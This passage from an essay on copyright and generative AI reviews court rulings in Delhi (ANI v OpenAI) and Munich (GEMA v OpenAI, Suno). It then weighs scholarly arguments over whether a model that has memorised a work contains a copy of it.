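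The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. It has also drawn criticism from outside copyright law. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, and he says no competition authority has found that they can. If he is right, a publisher could win the right to refuse but lack the bargaining power to use it.

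### News in Delhi and lyrics in Munich

The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI and asked for an interim injunction, an order that would apply until the trial. Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused the request on 24 July 2026. Prasad (2026), in *OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement*, and Srivastava, in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*, report that he found OpenAI had not infringed copyright by storing ANI's material for training. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the ruling the first Indian decision on whether such training infringes copyright.

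The judge also weighed the public interest. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge thought an injunction would harm millions of users, and that nobody could afford to develop language models if training required licences from many sources. That argument is about the cost of training, and is of little help in deciding whether a chatbot may retell an ANI report.

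Thapliyal's *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal* (2026) reports that the court sent OpenAI notice of the appeal on 15 September. ANI's main argument, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026), is that Indian law provides for "fair dealing" and not "fair use". Fair dealing covers only purposes that the statute lists, such as criticism or reporting current events, whereas American fair use is open-ended.

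The Munich court reached a very different result on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT returned the lyrics of well-known songs. According to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), the court found that the lyrics' presence in the model was itself a reproduction under copyright law, and that the answers, which took only simple prompts to produce, were a further infringement. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for those answers.

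The court inferred from the output that the model had stored the lyrics. The lawyer Andrés Guadamuz explains in TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* that the judges thought the matching lyrics were too long and complex to be a coincidence. It was enough that someone with suitable tools could, with some probability, make the work perceptible again. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) translates a passage in which the court adds that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail".

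Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) disputes the common reading that the judgment outlaws training. The court accepted that the exception for text and data mining can cover training, but held that it doesn't cover memorisation. On that view a developer may train a model on a song, but the model's weights must not contain the song, which is hard to guarantee with any known method of training a large model.

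In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a commentator objects that the court was wrong to call memorisation reproduction. Guadamuz also disliked some of the court's language but agreed with it that there had been a reproduction. San Miguel, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, expected the finding on storage to be tested on appeal.

The same Munich chamber has extended its reasoning to music. Conventus Law reports that the chamber found the music generator Suno liable for damages over six compositions. It applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defence.

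### Is a memorised text a copy?

The Munich court and the English court that ruled on Stable Diffusion disagree about whether a model can itself be a copy, and American courts have not yet decided. If a model's weights are an infringing copy, an American judge could order them destroyed, and every company that distributes them may be distributing the copied book.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it under copyright law, though they take no position on whether such copies infringe. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen mocked this line of thought by proposing to sue toothpick makers. He wrote that you could read that day's *New York Times* off a toothpick with exact enough measurements and the right code.

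The joke works because the measurements would have to contain the newspaper. Comparing a model's output for passages inside and outside its training data shows whether the prompt is supplying the text in this way.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* makes a better objection. It argues that an encrypted PDF nobody can unlock is not a copy in the legal sense, even though it holds as much information as an ordinary one, because nobody can read the work from it. Similarly, researchers can partly reconstruct a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it, but few people would say the brain contains a copy. Extracting a text from a model also takes effort and prior knowledge, such as the opening words of *The Great Gatsby*.

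This argument is persuasive for passages that only an expert can recover after thousands of attempts, but much less so for *Harry Potter*, which Llama 3.1 70B will recite at length when given a short snippet.

Lemley and Cooper's proposal separates those two cases. They predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

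But "straightforward" has no fixed meaning. Llama 3.1 70B returned far more of *Beloved* from long prompts than from short ones, so the same weights could pass or fail depending on prompt length. Filters raise a similar problem, because the same model might contain a copy when it runs on somebody's laptop but not when it runs behind a company's safeguards.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* proposes looking only at outputs and asking whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether it would arise without access to the original. These questions also work for a retold novel. Memorisation would still help an author prove access, which American law requires along with similarity. But someone has to see the outputs, and once a company has released a model's weights, nobody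 can monitor what the model writes on other people's computers.

The paper also puts much of the responsibility on users. It relies on American rulings about automated systems, including one that found that a cable television company's subscribers, rather than the company, made recordings because they chose the programmes. Wolters Kluwer's commentator, writing from a German perspective, similarly argues that providers should have a duty to install reasonable safeguards, but that most of the blame belongs to the person who sets out to extract a text.

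That is reasonable for someone who spends hundreds of turns getting a chatbot to produce a novel, but it fits ordinary recycling poorly. A subscriber who records a film has chosen that film, whereas a user who asks for a short story and gets a retelling of an obscure novel didn't choose the novel and may never have heard of it.
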